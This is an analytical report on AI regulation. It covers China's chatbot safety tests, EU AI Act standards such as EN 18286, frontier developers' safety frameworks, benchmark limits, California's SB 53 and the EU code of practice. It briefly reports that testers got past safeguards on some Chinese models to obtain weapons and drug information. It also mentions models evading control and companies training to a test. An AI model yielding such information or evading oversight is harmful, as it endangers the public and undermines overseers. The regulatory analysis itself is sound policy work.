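Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested chatbots with difficult questions about socialist core values. ByteDance's chatbot ranked first with a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 7.1%, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, which draws on the Financial Times. Pass rates depend heavily on who writes the questions, and these were deliberately hard, so ByteDance's chatbot could still have passed the official test.

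The evidence on physical safety is more worrying. China Media Project's *China’s Global AI Firewall* reports that testers easily obtained dangerous information about weapons and drugs from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. The testers were trying to defeat the safeguards, which is a harder test than a list of plain questions, and developers elsewhere have the same problem. But a service can evidently satisfy the Chinese authorities on politics and still be unsafe in ways that matter more to most other regulators.

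### Enforcement

China's regulators do act against companies that skip the procedure. In March 2026, the internet regulator in the city of Wuxi summoned a company that had not registered its AI application or carried out the required safety evaluation, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

A national campaign began the next month. By early July, regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to the CAC's announcement in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The targets included failure to file or register, weak content filtering, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. Regulators in Zhejiang province had companies rerun tests frequently as part of their fixes. Huawei added filing and labelling checks to its app store,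 which could stop an unfiled app from reaching many users without an official having to find it.

The total of 14,000 is more than six times the number of services and applications on the register in October. This suggests that many products operated outside the system, but the CAC didn't break the figure down by offence, and some of the products may not have needed to file. The announcement doesn't mention any company that lost its filing because its pass rate fell below 90%. Officials can spot a missing filing number or label much more easily than a drop in the pass rate.

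The penalties can be mild. In April, regulators punished three platforms for missing labels, using measures such as inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problem, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Regulators also penalised the individuals responsible, which may worry managers more than a warning to the company.

### Objections to the tests

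The most obvious objection to the standard is that it serves censorship. Woo (2025), in The Wall Street Journal, describes the pre-launch test as ideological, and according to an earlier Journal report, about half the questions models had to refuse concerned political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. The standard also covers terrorism, discrimination and privacy, which many democracies regulate too. But the bank of questions that a model should refuse only has to cover the first two groups of risks, so a company can leave out questions about self-harm or medical dangers.

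This is a decisive reason not to copy the list of risks, but another country could still copy the method. It could keep the minimum samples, the paired refusal marks and the monthly updates, and write questions about medical errors or fraud instead. It might not get the same enforcement, however, because the Chinese government has a strong interest of its own in what chatbots say about politics and may not put as much effort into checking medical advice.

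Companies can also train for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but doesn't require separate questions for the final assessment. The monthly updates help a little, and the regulator's own questions help more if they stay secret.

The standard's largest gap for high-risk sectors is that its pass marks are the same for every use. A chatbot that writes poems and one that gives medical information both need 90%. For medical, financial and similar services, the standard adds only a general principle that they must take protective measures "appropriate to the level of risk". It sets no separate limit on factual errors, although it suggests that users should need no more than four clicks to keep their conversations out of the training data. It covers only services offered to the public, so a tool used only by a hospital's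 own doctors would fall outside it.

Still, even a small company can read the standard, count what it has to test and estimate the cost before it starts. It couldn't do that with any of the Dumfries House Principles. Regulators get reports in a similar form from every applicant, which helps explain how they can handle dozens of filings a month. By Kaplow's reasoning, having more than a thousand similar services is a good reason to write the rule in advance.

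Regulators could fix much of the severity problem without giving up these advantages. For each of the most dangerous risks, such as help with weapons or advice that endangers a patient, they could require a separate test of 300 questions with no failures. By the rule of three, a service that passed would probably have a failure rate below 1% on those questions. At a minute per answer, each extra risk would take reviewers five hours.

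## The European Union's AI Act and its technical standards

The European Union's AI Act covers far more uses of AI than China's standard for chatbots, but doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. It entered into force in August 2024 and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices and lifts. The act describes in broad terms what these systems must achieve, and private standards organisations write the technical detail, as they have done for other EU product laws since 1985.

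Companies don't have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in July 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready.

### Following the accuracy duty from law to practice

Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. A robust system keeps working when its inputs contain errors or conditions change. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or what level is appropriate.

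Suppose a company sells software that marks university entrance exam essays and gives the same grade as an experienced examiner 90% of the time. If 50,000 students sit the exam, 5,000 of them get a different grade from the one the examiner would have given. Two human examiners might agree with each other even less often, perhaps 85% of the time. Article 15 doesn't specify whether 90% is enough, or whether an error of one grade should count the same as an error of three.

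Several organisations have to act before this duty affects the exam software:

| Step | Who acts | What happens to the accuracy duty |
|---|---|---|
| Law | European Parliament and Council | Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level. |
| Request | European Commission | It asks for standards on accuracy and robustness. |
| Drafting | Experts in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | They write requirements and test methods. |
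| Approval | National standards bodies | They comment on the draft and vote on it. |
| Citation | European Commission | It reviews the standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. |
| Conformity assessment | The provider or an outside body | They check the system against the law before sale. |
| Market surveillance | National authorities | They investigate systems on sale, order repairs and impose fines. |

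CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission first requested standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and issued a revised request in 2025. It wants standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to its answers to common questions.

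*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An annex links the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they support.

European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as non-voting observers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

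### The presumption of conformity

A standard that the Commission has cited in this way is a "harmonised standard". If a system complies with it, the law presumes that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under this presumption of conformity, a public authority has to prove that the system breaks the law, instead of the company having to prove that it complies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models offers no such presumption.

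Suppose the exam software follows a cited standard on accuracy, and a national authority suspects that its grades are unreliable. The authority would have to show that the software breaches Article 15 despite meeting the standard. A competitor that had invented its own way of measuring accuracy would first have to convince the authority that its method was sound.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies can use other standards or develop their own solution. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a standard on quality management, gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on an in-house method based on a detailed risk assessment. But a small firm would probably find it cheaper to follow a harmonised standard than to defend its own approach, so many companies may treat the standards as if they were law.

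The content of a standard is therefore very important. If the accuracy standard tells the exam company how to test its software but lets it choose the pass mark, the company could choose a low one, follow every instruction and still benefit from the presumption. The authority could challenge the result, but it would have no agreed figure to cite.

### Who checks high-risk systems

For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system. The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Different rules apply to products that already have their own safety laws. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has approved.

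| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official substitutes; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which is often a notified body |

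A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system and technical documents against the act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the AI system. Nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before the system goes on sale, whereas the FDA examines a medical device maker's evidence before the device is sold.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Digital Omnibus that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI to such a product. But they must also have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications the Commission has adopted in their place, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without these standards, companies are more likely to need an assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified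 body, and member states have been slow to set up the system for approving these bodies. As a stopgap, bodies that already assess products under sector laws can assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Self-assessment is the only realistic way to cover thousands of systems quickly, but it makes enforcement depend on what authorities and providers do after a system is sold. National authorities can demand a provider's documents and data, order it to fix a system, or take the system off the market. Providers must report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights.

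Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small company with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. The limits are €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities false information, and €35 million or 7% for using AI in ways that the act bans. These fines are much larger than New York City's for unaudited hiring software, but they will deter companies only if authorities have the staff to find breaches.

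A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk, even though its use is on the act's list of high-risk uses, if the system poses no significant risk. The provider has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. Companies therefore have some discretion, but authorities have a list of those that have used it. New York City has no such list of employers that consider themselves exempt from its audits.

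### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, not accuracy. Voting on the standard closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal.

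Article 17 of the act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, which is the procedures, records and responsibilities that a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. The Commission asked for a new standard, EN 18286, because the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has different goals and definitions. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the law.

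The table applies some of the draft's main headings to the exam software. The examples are illustrative, and the final text may differ from the draft in its details.

| Part of the quality system | What the exam company might do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Quality objectives | Aim to match examiners' grades on 90% of essays | The 90% target |
| Verification and validation | Test each version on essays that examiners have graded | The number and type of essays |
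| Data management | Record where the training essays came from and who graded them | Which schools to include |
| Supply chain | Have its model supplier announce changes in advance | The length of notice |
| Changes to the system | Retest after an update | How thoroughly to retest |
| Monitoring after sale | Compare a sample of grades with examiners' grades every year | The sample size and what triggers a repair |

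An inspector can check whether the company has these procedures and follows them. For example, if the records show an update in March but no test until June, the company has probably broken its own rules. The supply-chain and change procedures could also help with the silent model updates that Abraham and Bucknall describe.

The draft standard sets requirements for a provider's processes but doesn't set an error rate for any system. It defines a quality objective as a measurable goal that the provider sets. One company could aim for its essay-grading system to match examiners on 95% of essays and another on 75%, and both could run well-documented quality systems. US bank regulators took much the same approach in their 2011 guidance on models.

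A single quality standard has to cover exam software, face recognition and heart monitors, and no one error rate would make sense for all three. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* notes that the standard isn't specific to any sector. The standard gives companies a clearer way to meet Article 17, but following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate enough under Article 15, so the announcement's claim that it "changes everything" is an exaggeration.

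It is slightly uncertain whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. The European Commission's revised request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. The Digital Omnibus refers more broadly to harmonised standards that also support providers' obligations. A court may eventually have to decide how much protection EN 18286 gives.

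EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard that the Commission had cited in the Official Journal by early December 2026. CEN-CENELEC describes it as one of the first in a larger set that will cover risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects. Until the accuracy and robustness standards are cited too, the exam company has to work out for itself how to show that its software meets Article 15.

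### Horizontal standards and sector profiles

The main dispute about the design of these standards is whether they should contain any thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai argue that horizontal standards, which cover every sector, can't set meaningful ones because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation may be dangerous in medical diagnosis.

The paper proposes two layers of standards. Horizontal standards would specify the methods, such as how to test a system on unfamiliar data and what records to keep. Sector profiles would add the operating conditions and pass marks for each type of use. As examples, the paper gives a clinical profile and a rail profile that draw on the same family of robustness tests. The table compares the two with illustrative details.

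| | Clinical profile | Rail profile |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency | A camera system that looks for obstacles on the track |
| Dangerous miss | It ranks a seriously ill patient as non-urgent. | It reports an obstacle too late for the train to stop. |
| Conditions to test | Different patient groups and shares of patients who are seriously ill | Different speeds, weather and light |
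| False alarms | Counted per patient | Counted per hour of travel |

Suppose each system raises a false alarm in one harmless case out of 10,000. A hospital with 200 non-urgent patients a day would get a false alarm about once every 50 days, which its doctors would hardly notice. The camera system, checking ten images a second for 18 hours a day, would raise about 65 false alarms a day from 648,000 images. A railway that tolerated one unnecessary stop in 1,000 hours would need an error rate of about one in 36 million images, or software that brakes only after several images give the same result.

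The profiles would also need different tests for missed detections. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.9 m/s² takes about 1.1 kilometres to stop. A system that detects every obstacle at 300 metres would score 100% in a test that ignored distance, but it would detect them too late for the train to stop. For the clinical system, Bisconti and Galisai suggest minimum sensitivity and specificity for a defined range of prevalence.

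They would also require the clinical system's confidence estimates to be reliable for each demographic group. Suppose the software gives 500 women and 500 men a 20% risk of serious illness, and 200 of these 1,000 patients are seriously ill. The estimate is correct overall, but if 120 of the 200 are women, the true risk was 24% for women and 16% for men, so the software understates women's risk. A horizontal standard can explain how to run this check, and the clinical profile can specify which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable.

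AI outputs vary, so Bisconti and Galisai don't expect two laboratories to get the same outputs. They propose that laboratories fix the software version and other settings, then vary the conditions in controlled ways and report how much the results change. A standard could, for example, accept two laboratories' accuracy figures as consistent if they were within one percentage point of each other. Providers would supply a test environment so that outsiders could rerun the tests without rebuilding the whole system.

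This division of labour would let laboratories reuse their tools across sectors and let experts in hospitals or railways choose figures that they understand. However, somebody has to write and update a profile for every important use. By Kaplow's reasoning, this work is easier to justify for exam marking or credit scoring than for a product that only three companies make. Authorities also have to cooperate. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a sector regulator and a digital regulator may each assume that the other is checking a particular control.

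Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must now ask the standards organisations for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the safety laws for their products together. These documents could become sector profiles for medical devices or lifts, but the regulation doesn't require them to contain thresholds. It also doesn't help with uses such as hiring and education, which those product laws don't cover.

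### Why drafters avoid value choices

Standards lack numbers partly because of technical difficulty. Mélanie Gornet, who studies AI standards, has found that drafters also use general wording to avoid making value choices. Suppose the exam software can either wrongly fail 2% of students or wrongly pass 6%, depending on how cautiously the company sets it. Engineers can measure both rates, but not which mistake is worse. A committee of companies, researchers and campaigners may agree only that the provider should "consider" both.

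Defenders of horizontal standards can reply that common methods are useful even without pass marks. If every exam company reports both error rates, calculated in the same way on essays from the same range of schools, a university can compare the products and an authority can spot the worst. Bisconti and Galisai similarly argue that assessors could work faster and more consistently if every provider organised its evidence in the same way. Without a common method, auditors in New York City disagreed even about which group to use as the comparison.

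The reply is sound, but comparable evidence doesn't determine when a product is bad enough to ban. Suppose two national authorities receive the same report of a 6% error rate. One could accept the rate as "appropriate" and the other order the software off the market, and both could defend their decisions under Article 15. The company would then face different rules in different countries, which the act was supposed to prevent. General wording also leaves the value choice about the students to the company, which has a financial interest in the answer.

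Common methods are still the right place to start, because choosing a sensible threshold requires comparable results. After a few years of reports, authorities could see what good products achieve and set minimums for the most common uses.

### How late standards delayed the law

The duties for listed uses such as hiring and education were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 three weeks before the August 2026 date. If that date hadn't moved, companies would have had to comply more than ten weeks before the Commission cited the first standard.

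The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. In the final regulation, the Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to the lack of standards and other guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They concluded that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing companies' costs.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
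| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

There is a good case for delaying the Act's duties until the standards are ready. Without standards, each provider has to work out its own way to prove compliance, and authorities have to judge evidence that comes in many forms. A company might spend heavily on a testing method and then have to replace it when the standard appears. Small firms would suffer most, since they have few lawyers and engineers to spare. The duties would also achieve little in countries that haven't appointed anyone to enforce them.

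Opponents of delay can answer that the act never depended on standards. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 notes that legislators write such requirements so that assessors can apply them "even in the absence of harmonized standards". The Commission can also adopt common specifications when standards are missing or inadequate. Delay also leaves people without the act's protection for longer. A hiring tool that screens 30,000 applicants a month will assess 480,000 people during the extra 16 months.

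Postponing the duties also rewards companies for being late. Those that help write the standards may benefit from a later start, and firms that prepared for August 2026 have spent money that their competitors saved. The final regulation limits this problem by setting fixed dates. Under the Commission's original proposal, the start would have depended on when the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible. If the remaining standards are late, legislators could postpone the duties again, but they would have to pass another law.

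The effects will last beyond 2027 because older systems get a grace period. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline and then put off improvements or describe them as minor.

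The case for delay is strongest for duties that need an agreed test and for systems that a notified body must assess, and much weaker for simpler duties. Even without a standard, the exam company could have told universities in August 2026 how accurate its software was and how it had measured this. Legislators could have kept the original date for duties like these and postponed the rest.

### Who writes the standards

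Letting private committees work out the details of a law on fundamental rights is controversial. The European Ombudsman has observed that CEN and CENELEC will have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk AI. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might be a new challenge for standards, but replied that more rights experts and civil society organisations were taking part in the standards work than for other product safety laws.

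In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the public to know who the experts work for, consultants to disclose their clients, and the committees to publish their minutes and working documents. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the later *Public.Resource.Org* ruling concerned public access to them.

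The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the finished standards. But it described standardisation as a private activity driven by the market and based on consensus, and said it couldn't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. The campaigners had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, and the Commission had replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly.

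Outsiders also have trouble following the work. Ongoing projects are confidential, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). National standards bodies and online shops also charge for standards. A student who wants to know which quality rules the exam company follows may have to buy the document, whereas China's standard for chatbots is free to read.

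The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the complaint on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open and made several suggestions. Her office publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

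Private drafting has advantages. The people who build AI systems know how those systems fail, and the Commission doesn't have enough engineers to write detailed standards for every product on the European market. Some confidentiality may also help experts speak frankly and change their minds. But these advantages don't justify hiding who employs the experts. Publishing a list of names and employers would take little effort, and readers of a standard on exam software would want to know whether the companies selling the software had written the accuracy tests.

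The question will matter more if the EU adopts sector profiles. EN 18286 leaves providers to set the difficult numbers, so its drafters made fairly few decisions about who bears the risk of error. A profile that allowed exam software to wrongly fail 2% of students would impose such a decision on the whole EU. Standards bodies could instead write the test methods while public authorities set the thresholds, as governments did for automated cars when they negotiated the cut-in formula at the United Nations.

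## Safety frameworks and laws for the most capable AI models

The same general-purpose AI model can summarise patient notes for a hospital, check loan documents for a bank and write code for a software company. Most of the rules in the earlier cases apply to a known use, such as one type of device under the FDA's special controls or one kind of decision under Regulation B. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test every use, because customers keep finding new ones. A hospital knows how it uses the model, but usually can't see how the developer trained it or when the developer changes it.

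Sharing a model also creates a risk that many institutions will have AI failures at the same time, which sector regulators can easily miss. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, cites a warning from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, about how many financial institutions now depend on the same few models. Suppose each of 200 banks has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. On average, two banks a year will have one, whether or not they share a model. If they use separate models that fail independently, usually only a few banks will have a failure in the same year. If they share a model and it is the cause, all 200 will have a failure together about one year in 100, and none will in the other years. An examiner who assesses one bank at a time would find the same 1% risk in both cases.

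Some dangers from AI aren't specific to any one sector. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used AI, and no hospital or bank regulator is responsible for preventing it. Companies and legislators have therefore written separate rules for the developers of the most capable models.

### How a company's safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for handling the most severe risks from its models. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. The five frameworks have much the same structure, but differ in their terms and in who makes the decisions.

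Anthropic, for example, currently has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for models that could help people make known weapons and a higher one for models that could help them make novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and tests), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The tests and safeguards in the table below are illustrative, but the people who decide are those named in Anthropic's 2025 framework.

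| Step | What the developer does | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Lists chemical and biological weapons as a severe risk | Which other dangers to include |
| Set the threshold | Separates help with known weapons from help with novel ones | How much help counts |
| Test the model | Compares novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine | Which harmless tasks can stand in for making a weapon |
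| Interpret the results | Decides whether the model has reached the threshold | How to treat an unclear result |
| Add safeguards | Blocks dangerous answers and protects the model's weights | How many attacks the safeguards must withstand |
| Decide on release | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide whether the measures are sufficient | How much remaining risk to accept |

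Every step involves judgement, even interpreting an experiment. Suppose 150 novices try a laboratory task, and 23 of the 75 with the model succeed, compared with 15 of the 75 without it. The success rates are 31% and 20%. The difference is about 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 24, so the model might not help at all or might more than double a novice's chance of success. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would require more than 250 people in each group. A developer that has to decide next month will probably not wait for that trial, and the cautious choice is then to treat the model as dangerous.

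The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks often don't explain why the company chose a threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. International standards are stronger on both points. Under ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, organisations define in advance the criteria for judging a risk. But these standards are often abstract, and ISO reviews them only every five years, which is a long time in AI.

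### What safety benchmarks can support

A regulator could try to replace some of this judgement with a required score on a safety benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

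If a law allowed at most 5% harmful answers on one of the other 131, two laboratories might well get the same score for the same model. But the regulator would struggle to explain why 5% was safe and 6% was not, because nothing links the score to harm outside the test. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, for example, users don't necessarily see half as much harmful text.

Most of the benchmarks (79%) mainly report the share of tests that a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. China's test for chatbots also ignores severity. And 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks.

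Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting a model's score for how often people ask each kind of question:

estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real questions on the subject

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using figures from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Requests involving hate were also nearly three times as common, so the formula gives about seven harmful answers per 100,000 questions for hate, compared with about one for self-harm.

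The potential harm from a model also depends on how many people use it. In a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both responded inadequately in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts, so they would count as equally safe under a maximum failure rate. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

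These estimates are rough. An AI system graded the answers, and it agreed exactly with experts on 77% of a sample of 30. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Yu and colleagues also call the counts in their review indicative. A benchmark based on an established framework can still be poor, and a few benchmarks without one may track harm quite well. But a legislature that wants a numerical threshold for frontier models needs more than a popular benchmark with a pass mark.

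### What California's SB 53 requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't set a pass mark. The text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For example, 100,000 chips each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. This threshold is the law's most measurable element, but it measures the size of the training run, not how dangerous the model is. The heaviest duties apply to developers of frontier models that, together with related companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

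A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must also cover the company's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

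The public sees only part of the evidence. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, although they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They also assess the risks of models they use internally and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to a California Assembly analysis.

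Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer might not have to report it until someone was hurt.

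A large developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The California Assembly analysis notes that the maximum was once $10 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The fine would matter to such a company only if there were many violations or if the court case damaged it in other ways.

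A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. This also gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that raises novices' success rate on a weapons-related task by more than ten percentage points, while another promises "appropriate mitigations". The Attorney General could test the first promise against the company's own data, but would have great difficulty showing that the second company had broken its promise. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

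### Whether California can verify what companies report

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assesses SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes how governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know most about the technology, so they design the safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check what they report.

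The report calls the law a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it finds that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several basic questions remain open, including how detailed a company's framework should be. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

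Compliance checking is the weaker part of SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law largely supports this. It doesn't require outside audits or provide for on-site inspections, and the companies themselves write the summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services.

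Whistleblower protection is therefore more important than it may look. Companies may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Contractors don't get this protection. Companies also may not make materially false statements about their risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

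No California agency can fill the gaps by writing more detailed requirements for the frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that legislators removed a provision letting the Attorney General make rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's main definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

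### What the EU code of practice adds

The European Union's code of practice covers similar topics and gives the authorities much more access. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signing the code is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

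| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company publishes and follows it | The company gives it to the EU's AI Office |
| Release of a model | The company publishes a summary of its tests | The company sends the AI Office a detailed report |
| Outside evaluators | The company states how far it used them | Normally required, with exceptions |
| Stolen weights | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable within five days |
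| Official access | Summaries and incident reports | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The powers and fines in the right-hand column come from the AI Act and apply to developers whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission could start using them on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can also order a company to recall a model. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

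The AI Office sees far more than the public does, because it can ask for the evidence behind the summaries that signatories publish of their frameworks and model reports. Signatories have to publish these summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outside researchers may learn more from California's law.

The code still mostly sets process requirements. It calls for developers to decide which risks are acceptable and explain why, and often to use at least the state of the art, but it doesn't specify an acceptable probability of disaster. Two signatories could set different limits, just as two essay-marking companies could set different quality objectives under EN 18286.

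### From a vague duty to a checklist

Commitment 8 of the code requires companies to make clear who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Companies could easily treat this duty as just drawing up an organisation chart. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how an authority can make such a duty more specific without changing the code's text.

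The report interprets the wording according to its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, and considers whether each demand would be proportionate. It then looks at good practice in other safety-critical industries, and finishes with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. The checklist covers Measure 8.1, which divides the work into four responsibilities. The table gives examples of questions an inspector could ask about each one.

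| Responsibility | What it involves | An inspector's question |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | Did a board committee discuss the last model's test results before release? |
| Ownership | Managing the risk day to day | Which executive answers for the risk of cyberattacks? |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | Does the head of this team report to someone other than the head of product? |
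| Assurance | Establishing whether the whole system works | When did internal auditors last examine the tests, and what did they find? |

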